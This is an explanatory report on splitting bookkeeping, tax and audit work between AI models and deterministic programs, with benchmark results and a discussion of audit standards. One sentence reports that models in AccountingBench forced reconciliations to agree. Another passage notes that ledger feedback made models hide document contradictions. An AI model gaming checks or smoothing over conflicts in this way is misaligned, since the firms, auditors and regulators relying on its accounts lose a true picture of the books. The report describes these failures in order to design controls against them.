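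| Model | Questions about banks' annual reports | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Any change in the text counted as a difference, so some of this variation may be harmless rewording. Two of the models were still consistent on database queries, which is encouraging because a query is a short program. Once a model has written a correct one, the firm can save it and run it every month without using the model again.

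### When a model writes the program

In 2022, two research groups, led by Luyu Gao and Wenhu Chen, published similar methods in which a model reads a problem and writes a short program to solve it, and an ordinary computer runs the program. In one of Gao's tests, on school mathematics problems with very large numbers, this raised the share of right answers from about 23% to 61%. The model still had to interpret the problem, but the program did the arithmetic. Chen's group also tested the method on questions about financial reports. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compared direct calculation with logic programs on tax law.

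A program that answers only one question doesn't save much checking, because the next question needs a new program. When micro1, a company that supplies AI training data, tested models on tax preparation, one model wrote a script to calculate a whole return. Its results were highly consistent, but it could not correct its errors along the way. A firm that wants to check a program once and run it many times needs one that works for every return.

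Han and colleagues had models write such programs. The models translated US tax forms and their official instructions into code, with a separate function for each box on a form. The researchers then ran the code on example returns for which they knew the right value of every box, and had the models correct the mistakes. In one method, the model revised the program as a whole. In another, it rewrote only the functions for boxes that were wrong. Finally, the researchers tested the programs on TaxCalcBench returns that the models had not seen. The share of 2025 returns that were entirely right was:

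| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | First version of program | Program revised as a whole | Program revised box by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Programs did much better than direct answers, although for the two Claude models most of the gain came from the corrections. The comparison may not use exactly the same returns. The percentages fit 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, although Han and colleagues describe a test of 51. But the gaps are too large for a difference in returns to explain them all.

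Corrections can also introduce mistakes. For the 2024 tax year, GPT-6's first program got every return right, but after it revised the program as a whole, only 86% were right. A firm should therefore keep the old version and rerun all its tests after every change.

One wrong formula can make many returns wrong. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 miscalculated the refund box, so it got every return with a refund wrong, and only 35% of all returns were right. But correcting that formula would have fixed all the returns it affected. If a model had made as many mistakes calculating each return directly, someone would have had to find and correct them one by one.

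### How to verify a program

Reading someone else's code can take as long as writing it, and Han and colleagues' program had more than 10,000 lines. Reviewers also miss many errors, as they did in Panko's spreadsheet experiments. So programmers verify a program by running it on test cases as well as reading the code.

The simplest test uses a case with a known answer, such as last month's payslips after an accountant has checked them. Its main weakness is that it tests only the rules that apply to that case. If none of the test returns for a tax program belongs to a widowed taxpayer, for example, any special rule for widowed taxpayers never runs. The 51 TaxCalcBench returns used 93% of the boxes on the 2025 forms, but only 73% of the branches, the alternative paths that a program takes in different circumstances. A program could therefore get a perfect score and still have errors in the other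 27%.

A program can also give the right answer to a test case despite a faulty rule. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an official answer program from a set of tax questions. The program correctly confirmed that a married couple with a taxable income of $42,876 owed $7,208. But its rules for three tax brackets checked only each bracket's upper limit, and $42,876 is below all three, so the program could also calculate two other amounts. The test didn't expose this because it checked only whether $7,208 was right.

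Han and colleagues used mathematical proofs to look for errors that tests miss. They compared the code for 50 boxes in Opus 5.5's program with reference versions. For each box, an AI coding tool tried to prove that the two versions always gave the same result or find an input for which they differed. It proved that 43 pairs always gave the same result. Opus's code was wrong for six of the other seven boxes. For the seventh, the reference was wrong because it used $400,000 instead of $200,000 for some widowed taxpayers.

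About 12% of the sampled boxes were wrong for at least some taxpayers, but Opus's corrected programs got more than 96% of boxes right on the test returns. Much of the gap is probably due to errors that affect only taxpayers in rare circumstances.

Some tests don't need a known answer. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) lists properties that any correct US income tax program should have:

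- Someone who earns less than the standard deduction owes no tax.
- Higher wages never reduce the tax, and an extra dollar of wages never adds more than 50 cents.
- A couple with one earner never pays more on a joint return than a single person with the same income.

A computer can test these on millions of invented taxpayers. But a program that calculates half the correct tax for everyone would pass all three, so a firm still needs some cases with known answers.

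The firm can test a model-built spreadsheet in a similar way by changing an employee's hours. If her pay doesn't change, the model may have typed in a fixed number instead of a formula, as happened in some of the *Finch* spreadsheets.

A second implementation is another program for the same task, preferably written by someone else. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* compared model-written tax rules with TAXSIM, an established tax calculator, on 200 invented returns for each year from 2013 to 2022. The comparison revealed three discrepancies that nothing else had exposed.

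*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) used this method for a simulated town in which 100 AI agents earned wages, ran businesses and bought things. A TypeScript program checked each simulation when it finished. A separate Python program then recalculated every main result from the raw records and tested whether the change in each agent's money equalled the sum of that agent's transactions. This test is stricter than checking the town's total, which would still be right if a payment went to the wrong agent.

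Of the Python program's 19 checks, 17 passed in all 91 simulations. One of the other two compared two measures of inequality, which often differed by about 0.001 because one program had read the town's data after a later simulation changed it. The other compared two counts of the text that the models had processed, which differed in all 18 simulations that used one model because only one count included that model's failed outputs. Both differences arose because the two programs had used slightly different data, not because of bad arithmetic, so a person rereading the formulas could easily have missed them.

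But the same team was responsible for both programs. If Regmi and colleagues had misunderstood how wages should work, both programs could have contained the mistake, just as Knight and Leveson's students made the same geometry error in separate programs. A payroll company would get better evidence by comparing its results with the tax authority's examples.

### When everyone trusts the program

The biggest danger of a deterministic program is that people take consistent results for correct ones. From 1999, the UK Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in thousands of branches. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, ran many of these branches. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

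Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved 8,000 pounds in cash to a smaller branch. The screen didn't clear when she recorded the delivery, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon counted the same cash four times. As a result, the smaller branch seemed to be missing 24,000 pounds.

Staff found such differences by counting the cash and comparing it with the ledger, so the cross-check worked. But when explaining the differences, the Post Office too readily assumed that the software was right and the person was wrong. Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In July 2025 the chair of the public inquiry, Wyn Williams, reported a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves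 because of what happened to them.

Williams also concluded that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists what executives knew, and when, among the inquiry's other subjects. Post Office chair Nigel Railton says in *We apologise unreservedly* that victims have received more than £1.2 billion in total.

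Running Horizon again on the same records would have given the same shortfall. To find the mistake, someone needed evidence from outside the accounts, such as the fact that only one bag of cash had left the first branch. So a firm needs to keep such evidence even after it has verified its program, and let the people it might accuse see it. It should also investigate the software whenever it can't explain a difference. The Post Office had little financial reason to do this, because the subpostmasters bore most of the loss when Horizon was wrong.

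### Rules that change and cases that nobody expected

Verifying a program once is enough only while the rules it applies stay the same. For 2024, most US taxpayers could deduct at most 10,000 dollars of state and local taxes. For 2025, the limit is 40,000, minus 30% of any income above 500,000, but never less than 10,000. Someone with an income of 550,000 can deduct up to 25,000. A program with the old rule would still allow only 10,000, and nothing in its output would look wrong.

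Keeping up with such changes takes a lot of work. Han and colleagues report that the tax code in OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, grew from 14,114 lines for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025. Direct File, the US tax authority's own filing system, cost 16 million dollars and took more than two years to build. Models can probably make writing the code much cheaper, but someone still has to verify the changes.

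Suppose updating and verifying the payroll program takes 600 minutes a year. The company with ten employees produces 120 payslips a year, and the program saves nine minutes on each, or 1,080 minutes a year. Subtracting the yearly update leaves 480 minutes, so the company needs five years to recover the original 2,400 minutes. If it produced fewer than 67 payslips a year, it would never recover them.

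Programs also receive inputs their authors didn't expect. For example, an employee might work abroad for half a month and owe tax in two countries. A program without a rule for this may apply the ordinary one, so a safer program rejects any payslip outside the conditions the company has verified.

Rejected payslips can use up the time that the program saves. If the program rejects 10% of payslips and a person takes an hour to work out each one by hand, the average payslip takes six minutes longer. The saving falls from nine minutes to three, and the break-even point rises from 267 payslips to 800. If the program rejects 15%, it saves no time. But if a model handles the rejected 10% and each takes ten minutes to check, the break-even point is only 300 payslips.

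Rules work less well for choosing accounts, because suppliers can describe their work however they like. A rule could put any invoice with the word "clutch" under "vehicle repairs", but it would fail if the mechanic wrote "new friction plate", which is part of a clutch, or if the clutch was for a machine in the workshop. A firm could keep adding words and exceptions, but it would have to test each addition, and the next invoice might still use a word not on the list.

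## How should steps be divided between a model and deterministic tools?

A fixed rule may not recognise a "new friction plate" as part of a clutch. A model probably will, but it may then add up the month's repairs wrongly. A firm can avoid both problems by using a model to classify the repairs and a program to add them up.

### A rule for assigning each step

For each step, the firm can ask three questions in order:

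1. Can someone write down a rule that covers the step? If so, a program should do it, because the firm has to verify the program only once for each version of the rule.
2. If not, can a program test the model's answer against a figure that the model didn't produce? If so, the model does the step, the program tests every answer, and a person sees only the failures.
3. If no such test exists, or if it misses a common kind of error, how much would a missed error cost? The firm can accept cheap errors and measure them with a sample. A person should check the expensive cases against the source document.

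Some steps need splitting before these questions have clear answers. Multiplying a price by a VAT rate follows a rule, but choosing the right rate requires reading the invoice to find out what the firm bought and where the supplier is. The model can read those two facts, and a program can apply the rate.

The break-even condition from earlier helps with the third question. With p for the model's accuracy, d for the check's detection rate, and L, R and C for the minutes that a missed error, a repair and a check take, the check is worthwhile if

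(1 − p) × d × (L − R) > C

Suppose the model chooses the right account 95% of the time. A person checking its work needs three minutes to choose the account again from the invoice, finds 90% of the errors, and fixes each in a minute. The check is worthwhile only if a missed error would lead to more than about 68 minutes of work. A wrong account for a small purchase would usually lead to less, but recording the purchase of a van as a repair could easily lead to more if the firm has to amend its tax return.

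### The 1,000 invoices, step by step

The table applies the rule to the firm's monthly invoices. The last step concerns variances, which are differences between actual figures and the budget.

| Step | Who does it | Check on every item | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Model | Net plus VAT equals the total, and the amount agrees with the order or the supplier's electronic file, if there is one | Failed checks, unknown suppliers, large amounts with no second record |
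| Choosing the account | Model, using the firm's list of accounts and written policy | The account is one the supplier's invoices usually go to | New suppliers, unusual accounts, any purchase large enough to be an asset |
| Calculating VAT | Program, using the facts the model has read | The result equals the VAT on the invoice | Differences beyond rounding, suppliers abroad |
| Posting | Program | Debits equal credits, and each invoice appears exactly once | Duplicates, missing invoices, dates in a month the firm has already closed |
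| Matching payments | Program if the payment quotes an invoice number, otherwise the model proposes a match | The amounts agree, and no invoice has two payments | Part payments, payments that fit several sets of invoices |
| Totalling | Program | Supplier balances add up to the control account, and the ledger agrees with the bank | Any unexplained difference, which stays in a suspense account |
| Explaining variances | Model drafts, person decides | A program recalculates every figure in the draft from the ledger | Every large variance |

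The list of usual accounts would miss a van bought from the garage, so a person checks large purchases whatever account the model chose. The firm also needs to redo a random sample of the entries that passed, to find errors its rules don't cover.

A program helps least with explaining variances. Suppose repairs cost 7,200 in a month with a budget of 3,000, and the model writes that two vans needed new gearboxes at 2,100 each. A program can confirm that both entries exist and add up to the extra 4,200. But the firm may have cancelled a maintenance contract that used to cover such work, in which case the overspending will continue. The sums are the same either way, so someone who knows the business has to determine the cause.

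Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, describes a small job divided in roughly this way. GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, read the documents for 59 transactions and used typed commands to enter them into accounting software, which kept the books. The run took 68 minutes and cost $2.73, and the net VAT was within 7 pence of the figure people had prepared. But the test covered only one quarter of his own company's books. People had also found the invoices and worked out circumstances that the documents didn't show, which the model received as notes. An accurate VAT total is also weak evidence that the accounts are right, because the VAT on a clutch is 200 whether the purchase is entered under "vehicles" or "vehicle repairs".

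### Do results by task type help?

In principle, a firm could use benchmark results to decide which steps need the most checking. DualEntry, which sells accounting software with built-in AI, tests models on 101 tasks of eight types and marks each answer right or wrong. Its *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 led in April 2026 with 79.2% overall. The model scored 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but 50% on closing the month, which includes accruals and depreciation.

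That pattern is plausible, since closing the month takes more steps and judgement. But DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) lists only 12 month-end tasks, so a score of 50% is six right answers. With so few tasks, the model's true success rate on similar ones could be from about 20% to 80%.

The overall scores have also changed for reasons other than better models. Chun (2026), in *AI Accounting Benchmark*, reported a score of 38.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Abaza (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, reported that the same model had reached 80.2% by August, which is 42 more right answers out of 101, but doesn't explain the change. Chun, who is DualEntry's finance chief, acknowledges in *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* (2026) that how prompts are worded and tasks are framed affects the results.

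The August ranking covers 42 models. Grok 4.5 is first at 84.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scores 72.3%, below the older Opus 4.6. Abaza gives only overall scores, so the ranking doesn't show whether newer models have caught up on closing the month. A firm would learn more by testing its chosen model on its own old invoices, one step at a time.

### What happens when a ledger does the adding?

*FinBalance*, published in June 2026, gives better evidence about totalling, one row of the table. It has 710 invented sets of accounting documents, each covering a month, quarter or year of one business and containing invoices, bank statements, contracts and some irrelevant documents. People wrote the business scenarios, accounting policies and tax rules, and a deterministic program combined them into sets and calculated the right answers. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller collection of 143 sets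 and rejected none.

In 480 of the sets, the documents are consistent. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents that support each one, and produce a balance sheet, which lists what the business owns and owes at the end of the period. No model got more than 46.5% of the balance sheets exactly right.

A balance sheet can be wrong because the entries are wrong or because correct entries were added up incorrectly. To distinguish these errors, the researchers replayed each model's entries through a deterministic ledger, starting from the opening balances, and compared the resulting balance sheet with the correct one. Suppose a business starts with 5,000 in the bank, receives 2,000 from a customer and pays a garage 1,200. A model might record both transactions correctly but add the 1,200 instead of subtracting it, and report 8,200. Replaying the same two entries gives the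 correct balance of 5,800.

| Model | Balance sheets right as reported | Balance sheets right after replay | Entries written, as a share of those needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |

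DeepSeek Chat improved from 6.7% to 47.3% when a ledger added up its entries, though the entries themselves were no better. Gemini 3 Flash overtook GPT-5, which gained nothing because it had already added up its entries consistently. Grok 4.3 gained little because it wrote only 40% of the entries needed, and the ledger couldn't supply the rest.

Even with a ledger, every model got at least 45% of the balance sheets wrong, and most of the errors were in the hardest sets. In one set of runs, Gemini's replayed balance sheets were all correct for the easiest documents and 46% correct for the hardest. The entries may also contain more errors than these scores reflect, because the test compares the totals for each section of the balance sheet. If a clutch costing 1,000 is recorded under "office expenses" instead of "vehicle repairs", profit falls by the same amount and the section totals are the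 same.

The six models were not the strongest available. Five ran without reasoning, the working many models generate before they answer, and GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers also tried a reasoning model from DeepSeek, but too many of its answers were unreadable to the scoring program. They tested no Claude Opus or Gemini Pro model, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 came out later. The documents were clean text, so the results don't include errors from misreading scans.

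### Right entry, wrong document

Citations were the most common problem in Gemini 3 Flash's entries. On the smaller collection, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. The scoring was a little strict, because citing one document too many or too few counted as wrong. But an auditor who followed those citations would often fail to find the evidence for a correct entry.

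Showing the model only the relevant documents reduced the share by 26.4 points, while stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced it by only 1.4 points. The main difficulty therefore seems to be picking the right document from many similar ones, and a program can often make that choice unnecessary. If the program gives the model one invoice at a time and attaches that invoice's number to the resulting entry, the model can't cite another invoice by mistake.

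Dividing the steps is harder when an entry depends on several documents. In one FinBalance example, a manufacturer receives a bill for £37,480.16 and records it as $49,601.24 at that day's exchange rate. By the time it pays, the pound has risen and the payment comes to $51,422.78, a loss of $1,821.54. The evidence is spread over the bill, an exchange-rate notice, a payment advice and a bank statement. A program can calculate the loss, but if the documents don't share a reference number, a model may have to work out which ones belong together.

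Across the 480 consistent sets, the scoring program counted only 85 wrong accounts in Gemini's work, compared with 1,033 missing entries. The true number of wrong accounts is higher, because the program counted an entry with both the wrong account and the wrong documents as one missing entry and one extra entry. In the crypto-asset test by Khattab and colleagues, choosing the account was the main weakness. FinBalance may make that choice easier because it gives models a closed list of accounts and fixed policies, which suggests that a firm can reduce these errors by shortening its list of accounts and writing down its policies.

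The remaining 230 sets contain a deliberate contradiction, and the right response is to name it and write no entries. The six models noticed a contradiction in 80% of their attempts and named the right kind in 72%. They named it 98% of the time when a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its own transactions, but only 60% of the time when an invoice's net price and tax didn't add up to its total. A program can find every such invoice with one addition per invoice. The models did worst, at 23%, when a business reclaimed tax that its documents didn't support, which would be much harder to test with a program.

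### Should the model see the ledger's result?

The researchers also tried sending the ledger's results back to the model. If a model's balance sheet disagreed with its own entries, they gave it the difference for each section and one chance to revise, but no information about the right answer. On the smaller collection, this raised the share of exactly right balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

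But all three then identified fewer contradictions. The share they identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. These losses are only 3, 4 and 12 sets, because the smaller collection has 23 contradictory sets. Gemini's loss could easily be chance, but Haiku's is too large to dismiss. The researchers think this happens because a list of differences pushes the model towards making the figures agree when it should report that the documents conflict.

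A firm has no reason to accept this trade-off for totals. In 45 sets, Gemini's entries led to the right balance sheet, but the balance sheet it reported was wrong. Generating three new answers for each set and using the ledger to choose among them got 29% of the balance sheets right, while one round of feedback got 84% right. Using the ledger's own balance sheet would have got all 45 right and left no difference for the model to remove.

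Feedback makes more sense for errors that the ledger can detect but not correct, such as an entry that doesn't balance. The firm can reduce the risk by checking for contradictions first. If the invoice and the order don't match, that exception should stay open until a person closes it, even if the model later produces figures that match.

### Checks that run without being asked for

A model may not use a helpful tool even when it has access to one. In some *FinBalance* runs, Gemini 3 Flash had optional tools such as a calculator and a document search but rarely used them. Instructions to follow a set procedure or check its own work changed the share of correct balance sheets by at most 2.5 percentage points. The share improved greatly only when the ledger comparison ran automatically.

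Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, found a similar reluctance over a longer period. They put 11 models in charge of a simulated lending company for up to 132 months. Each month, the model could close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Closing the books was the only way to get accurate, up-to-date accounts. Two experienced finance professionals chose it for 94.3% of their actions. The models chose it for 0% to 28.1% of theirs, averaging about 12.5%.

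Closing the books used up the month's only action, so the choice was harder than in ordinary bookkeeping, where a firm can reconcile its bank account and still borrow. But the models took no action in 58% to 99% of their turns. The final score penalized requests for information but apparently not closing the books, so in those months the models could have had accurate accounts without losing points or giving up another action. GPT-5.4 examined the company at the start, never updated its analysis, and did nothing in nearly every month until the cash ran out.

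This is good evidence that models neglect optional bookkeeping, but much weaker evidence that the neglect caused their failures. The small model Qwen3.5-9B closed the books most often, and its company survived in 80% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them almost as often, but its company survived in only 20%. The two professionals may also have had an advantage, because their experience matches that of the two experts who validated the simulator.

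A firm can remove the model's choice over whether to run a check by making the check part of the only route into the ledger. The model sends a proposed entry to a program, which tests it and then either posts it or returns it with a reason. The bank reconciliation runs on a schedule. The model must also lack permission to post entries directly, change the bank statement or edit the tests, or it could force a reconciliation to agree, as models did in AccountingBench. The firm then knows that the check ran on all 1,000 invoices without having to search the model's activity log.

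### What does a proof of correctness cover?

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) defines this arrangement mathematically, under the name Agentic Redux. Several AI agents (models that can take actions) each see part of the data and propose changes. A central program tests each proposal against a list of invariants, conditions that must always hold, and makes the change only if it would violate none of them.

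The central program is most useful for conditions that no single agent can test. In Sterling's example, a system has a budget of $100,000. One agent proposes to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each proposal is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. If both agents acted at once, neither would detect the overspending. The central program approves one proposal and then rejects the other.

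Under Sterling's main theorem, if the data satisfies every invariant at the start, no sequence of approved changes can produce data that violates one, whatever the models propose. This is narrower than Sterling's claim that on suitable problems the system's runs are "semantically guaranteed to be correct". Under another theorem, every decision adds exactly one line to a log, and nothing ever alters an earlier line. Both guarantees would be valuable in accounting, where a model's false claim about the remaining budget could then never lead to overspending.

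But "correct" here means only that the data satisfies the listed invariants. If a model misreads the clutch's price as 7,000 but the sums still agree, the central program will approve the entry and correctly log its approval. Invariants can test only data already in the system, and the invoice's amounts enter it when the model reads them. Sterling says the guarantee doesn't cover badly chosen invariants or whether outside information is recorded accurately.

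His healthcare example has the same limitation. The insurance rules for drug tests in an Arizona programme depend on how long ago a patient last tested positive. After more than 90 days, the programme covers three detailed tests in 90 days, but after a new positive result it covers only one every seven days. The central program prevents a billing agent from relying on the patient's old status once the new result is in the system. But if a model has misread the positive result as negative, the program will apply the wrong test limit.

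The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system gets any work done, since a system that rejected every invoice would satisfy it. In the version with a human supervisor, the supervisor can approve changes that violate the invariants. Sterling states that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix with the formal proofs, and that he caught errors in earlier versions, so the proofs should be checked independently. The main theorem is probably true anyway, because it rests on the simple idea that only one program can change the data and that this program tests every change first. The theorem doesn't show that the actual software does this, and Sterling recommends extra safeguards in case it has bugs.

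### Do stronger models make the division unnecessary?

Perhaps dividing the steps only works around the weaknesses of older models. GPT-5 already gained nothing from replay, and a model that can run code can write a script to add up the ledger. With a fixed division, someone also has to maintain the rules, and a model given only one invoice may lack the email in which the garage withdrew it.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Mercor, the AI recruiting company behind APEX-Accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 accountants on simplified versions of that benchmark's tasks. The model was right in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants*, all 12 accountants were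 licensed, and they averaged 5.5 years of experience.

This result is impressive but narrow. The 20 attempts covered only four well-specified scenarios, and even if they were independent, they would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. None of the models tested earlier on the full versions of the tasks was reliable, and results on longer jobs are also much worse. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that nearly every model scored 0% on finance assignments in GDPx, a November 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. One of those assignments involved searching about 2,000 files.

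Better models could overcome these limits, but there would still be little reason to stop using the ledger. A model that writes a script to add up the entries hands that step to a deterministic program, as the table does. But a new script each month needs a new check, so a strong model with a code tool suits one-off analyses better than monthly totals.

A stronger model should reduce how much work goes to people. If it chose the right account 99.5% of the time instead of 95%, the three-minute check would be worthwhile only when a missed error would create more than about 11 hours of work, up from 68 minutes. Most account choices would then no longer need a person to check them. The firm would still have to redo a sample of the choices from the invoices to find out whether the model was right 99.5% of the time.

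## What do auditors and regulators accept as a check?

Auditors also check whole companies largely by redoing a sample of the work. In an audit, an independent auditor examines a company's yearly accounts and then gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect the decisions of people who use them. The auditor needs reasonable assurance of this, which auditing standards define as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

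If a company has revenue of 60 million, its auditor might treat an error of 600,000 as material. She plans enough work to make it unlikely that errors of that size remain. She doesn't need to redo every entry, and one clutch wrongly recorded under "vehicles" wouldn't change her opinion.

### How auditing standards rank evidence

Suppose this company sells 500 machines a year, each with three years of maintenance. A typical contract charges 90,000 for the machine and 30,000 for the maintenance, or 120,000 in total. If the company delivers the machine on 1 October, by 31 December it has earned 90,000 for the machine and 2,500 for three of the 36 months of maintenance. The other 27,500 belongs to later years. But the company's AI model reads the contract and records all 120,000 as this year's revenue.

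An auditor could test this entry in several ways:

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the finance team how it treats maintenance | No, because the team may describe the right policy without knowing that the model ignored it |
| Recalculation | Adds up the revenue entries again | No |
| Confirmation | Asks the customer to state in writing what it owes | No, because the customer really does owe 120,000 |
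| Analytical procedures | Compares total revenue with the number of machines delivered | Only if the model made the same mistake on many contracts |
| Inspection | Reads the contract and the delivery note | Yes, if she notices the maintenance and knows the rule |
| Reperformance | Works out the revenue from the contract, then compares | Yes, if she knows the rule |

In its standard on audit evidence, the PCAOB ranks evidence mainly by its source and doesn't rank these procedures from best to worst. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. An original document is more reliable than a scan, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own. ISA 500, the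 international standard on audit evidence, lists the same procedures and generally treats evidence from independent outside sources as more reliable.

Evidence also has to be relevant. The customer's confirmation comes from an excellent source, but it is evidence about the debt and the error concerns timing, so collecting 500 such confirmations would not help.

Analytical procedures have the opposite weakness, in that they can miss an error that affects only a few contracts. If deliveries are spread evenly over the year, correct revenue from this year's contracts averages 95,000 each, or 47.5 million in total. If the model records the full price every time, the total is 60 million, and an auditor who knows how many machines left the factory will notice. But if the model makes the mistake on only ten contracts, the total is about 250,000 too high, and ordinary discounts could easily hide the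 difference.

An auditor therefore combines procedures. She might compare the total with deliveries, have a program recalculate every entry, and reperform the work on some of the contracts herself. The PCAOB allows her to test every item, particularly when she can automate the test effectively. She may also choose specific items, such as the 20 largest contracts, but she can't then project the result to the other 480. If two pieces of evidence conflict, she has to do enough further work to resolve it.

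### Testing records that a client's AI made

When an auditor relies on information that the company produced, the PCAOB allows her to test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the company's controls over them. Both options are available whether a person or a model produced the information.

The first option is easy to apply to the AI-made revenue entries. The auditor draws a sample of contracts, works out the revenue and compares her figures with the entries. She starts from the delivery notes to find sales the model never recorded.

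The second option is harder. A model has no fixed rule for her to test, so the company's main control will often be an employee who approves the model's entries. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors and company reporting, expects companies to keep effective oversight and control when they use AI in reporting. But a log of 500 approvals doesn't show whether the employee checked the entries. Reviewers in the copying and spreadsheet experiments missed around 40% of the errors. To find out whether the approvals are reliable, the auditor would have to redo some of the approved entries from the contracts.

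AI also complicates the use of outside documents. A carrier's delivery note is good evidence of when a machine arrived. But if the company uses a model to extract data from 500 scanned notes into a table and gives the auditor only the table, she is relying on the model's reading of the notes.

The PCAOB recently tightened its rules on technology-assisted analysis, which means using software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year starts in January, the first audit affected is the 2026 one, which will finish in early 2027. The amendments don't single out generative AI. The PCAOB says they are meant to reduce the risk that an auditor who uses such analysis will issue an opinion without enough evidence.

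One new paragraph covers information that a company received from an outside source and passes to the auditor electronically. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives shipping documents, purchase orders and cash receipts as examples. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company processed it. She also has to test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that should prevent such changes. For the table of delivery dates, she could compare a sample with the carrier's own records.

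The other changes listed in the Federal Register (2024) include considerations for investigating the items that a test picks out, and a rule that a procedure with two purposes must achieve both. Suppose the auditor's software flags 40 of 500 contracts because their revenue date comes before delivery. That may be enough to show her where the risk lies, but if she also wants to use the analysis as evidence that revenue is right, she has to investigate the 40 and have grounds for trusting the other 460.

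Some auditors found the new paragraph unclear. In July 2025, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a US body that represents audit firms, asked the PCAOB to delay it (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025). The PCAOB issued its policy statement that September and staff examples in October.

### Checking the auditor's own AI

Now suppose the audit firm has its own model read all 500 contracts and compare them with the client's entries. This could be much better than having a person read 60 of them. But the firm must know whether its model is right, and it can't use the client's records to find out because those are what it is testing.

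In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on this, which it describes as the first on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three categories, and all of them could affect the revenue test:

- The output may be wrong. The model might invent a term, distort it or leave it out, such as a clause that lets the customer return the machine.
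- The auditor may misuse a correct output. If the tool only sorts contracts by type, its list of "standard contracts" is no evidence that the revenue from them is right.
- The firm's method may not meet auditing standards. It might, for example, let the tool read the client's summaries instead of the contracts, so that even perfect reading would prove little.

The FRC names four ways to reduce these risks: designing the system well, testing and approving it before use, training and supervising staff, and having a person review its work. It sets no minimum for any of them. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) leaves the extent of checking to professional judgement, depending on the tool and its use, but states that the human auditor is always accountable. One example in the guidance is a tool that reviews contracts to help test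 revenue. In *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, a commentator calls misuse a particularly tricky risk because staff need to learn how sceptical to be as well as how to use the software.

Earlier guidance, the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), shows what such scepticism might involve. In its invented example, an audit firm uses AI to look for fraudulent journal entries. The model picks out entries that are unusual for the company being audited, so it can miss transactions that the company always posts to the wrong place. The firm therefore runs fixed rules alongside the model.

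The model then flags some entries because their values are uncommon for entries with that description. The audit team finds that the values are correct, but asks why the model flagged them. It begins to suspect the unflagged entries with the same description, which turn out to be genuine transactions with wrong descriptions. The team would have missed these errors if it had only cleared the flagged entries.

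The same thing could happen in the revenue test. If the client's model wrongly recorded the full 120,000 on 490 contracts and recorded ten correctly, a tool that looks for anomalies would flag the ten correct ones.

The FRC also lets firms adjust their documentation to how they check AI output. An auditor who uses a language model for research but traces every output back to the source it cites may be able to document less about the tool, because her conclusions don't depend much on it.

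### Did anyone measure whether audits got better?

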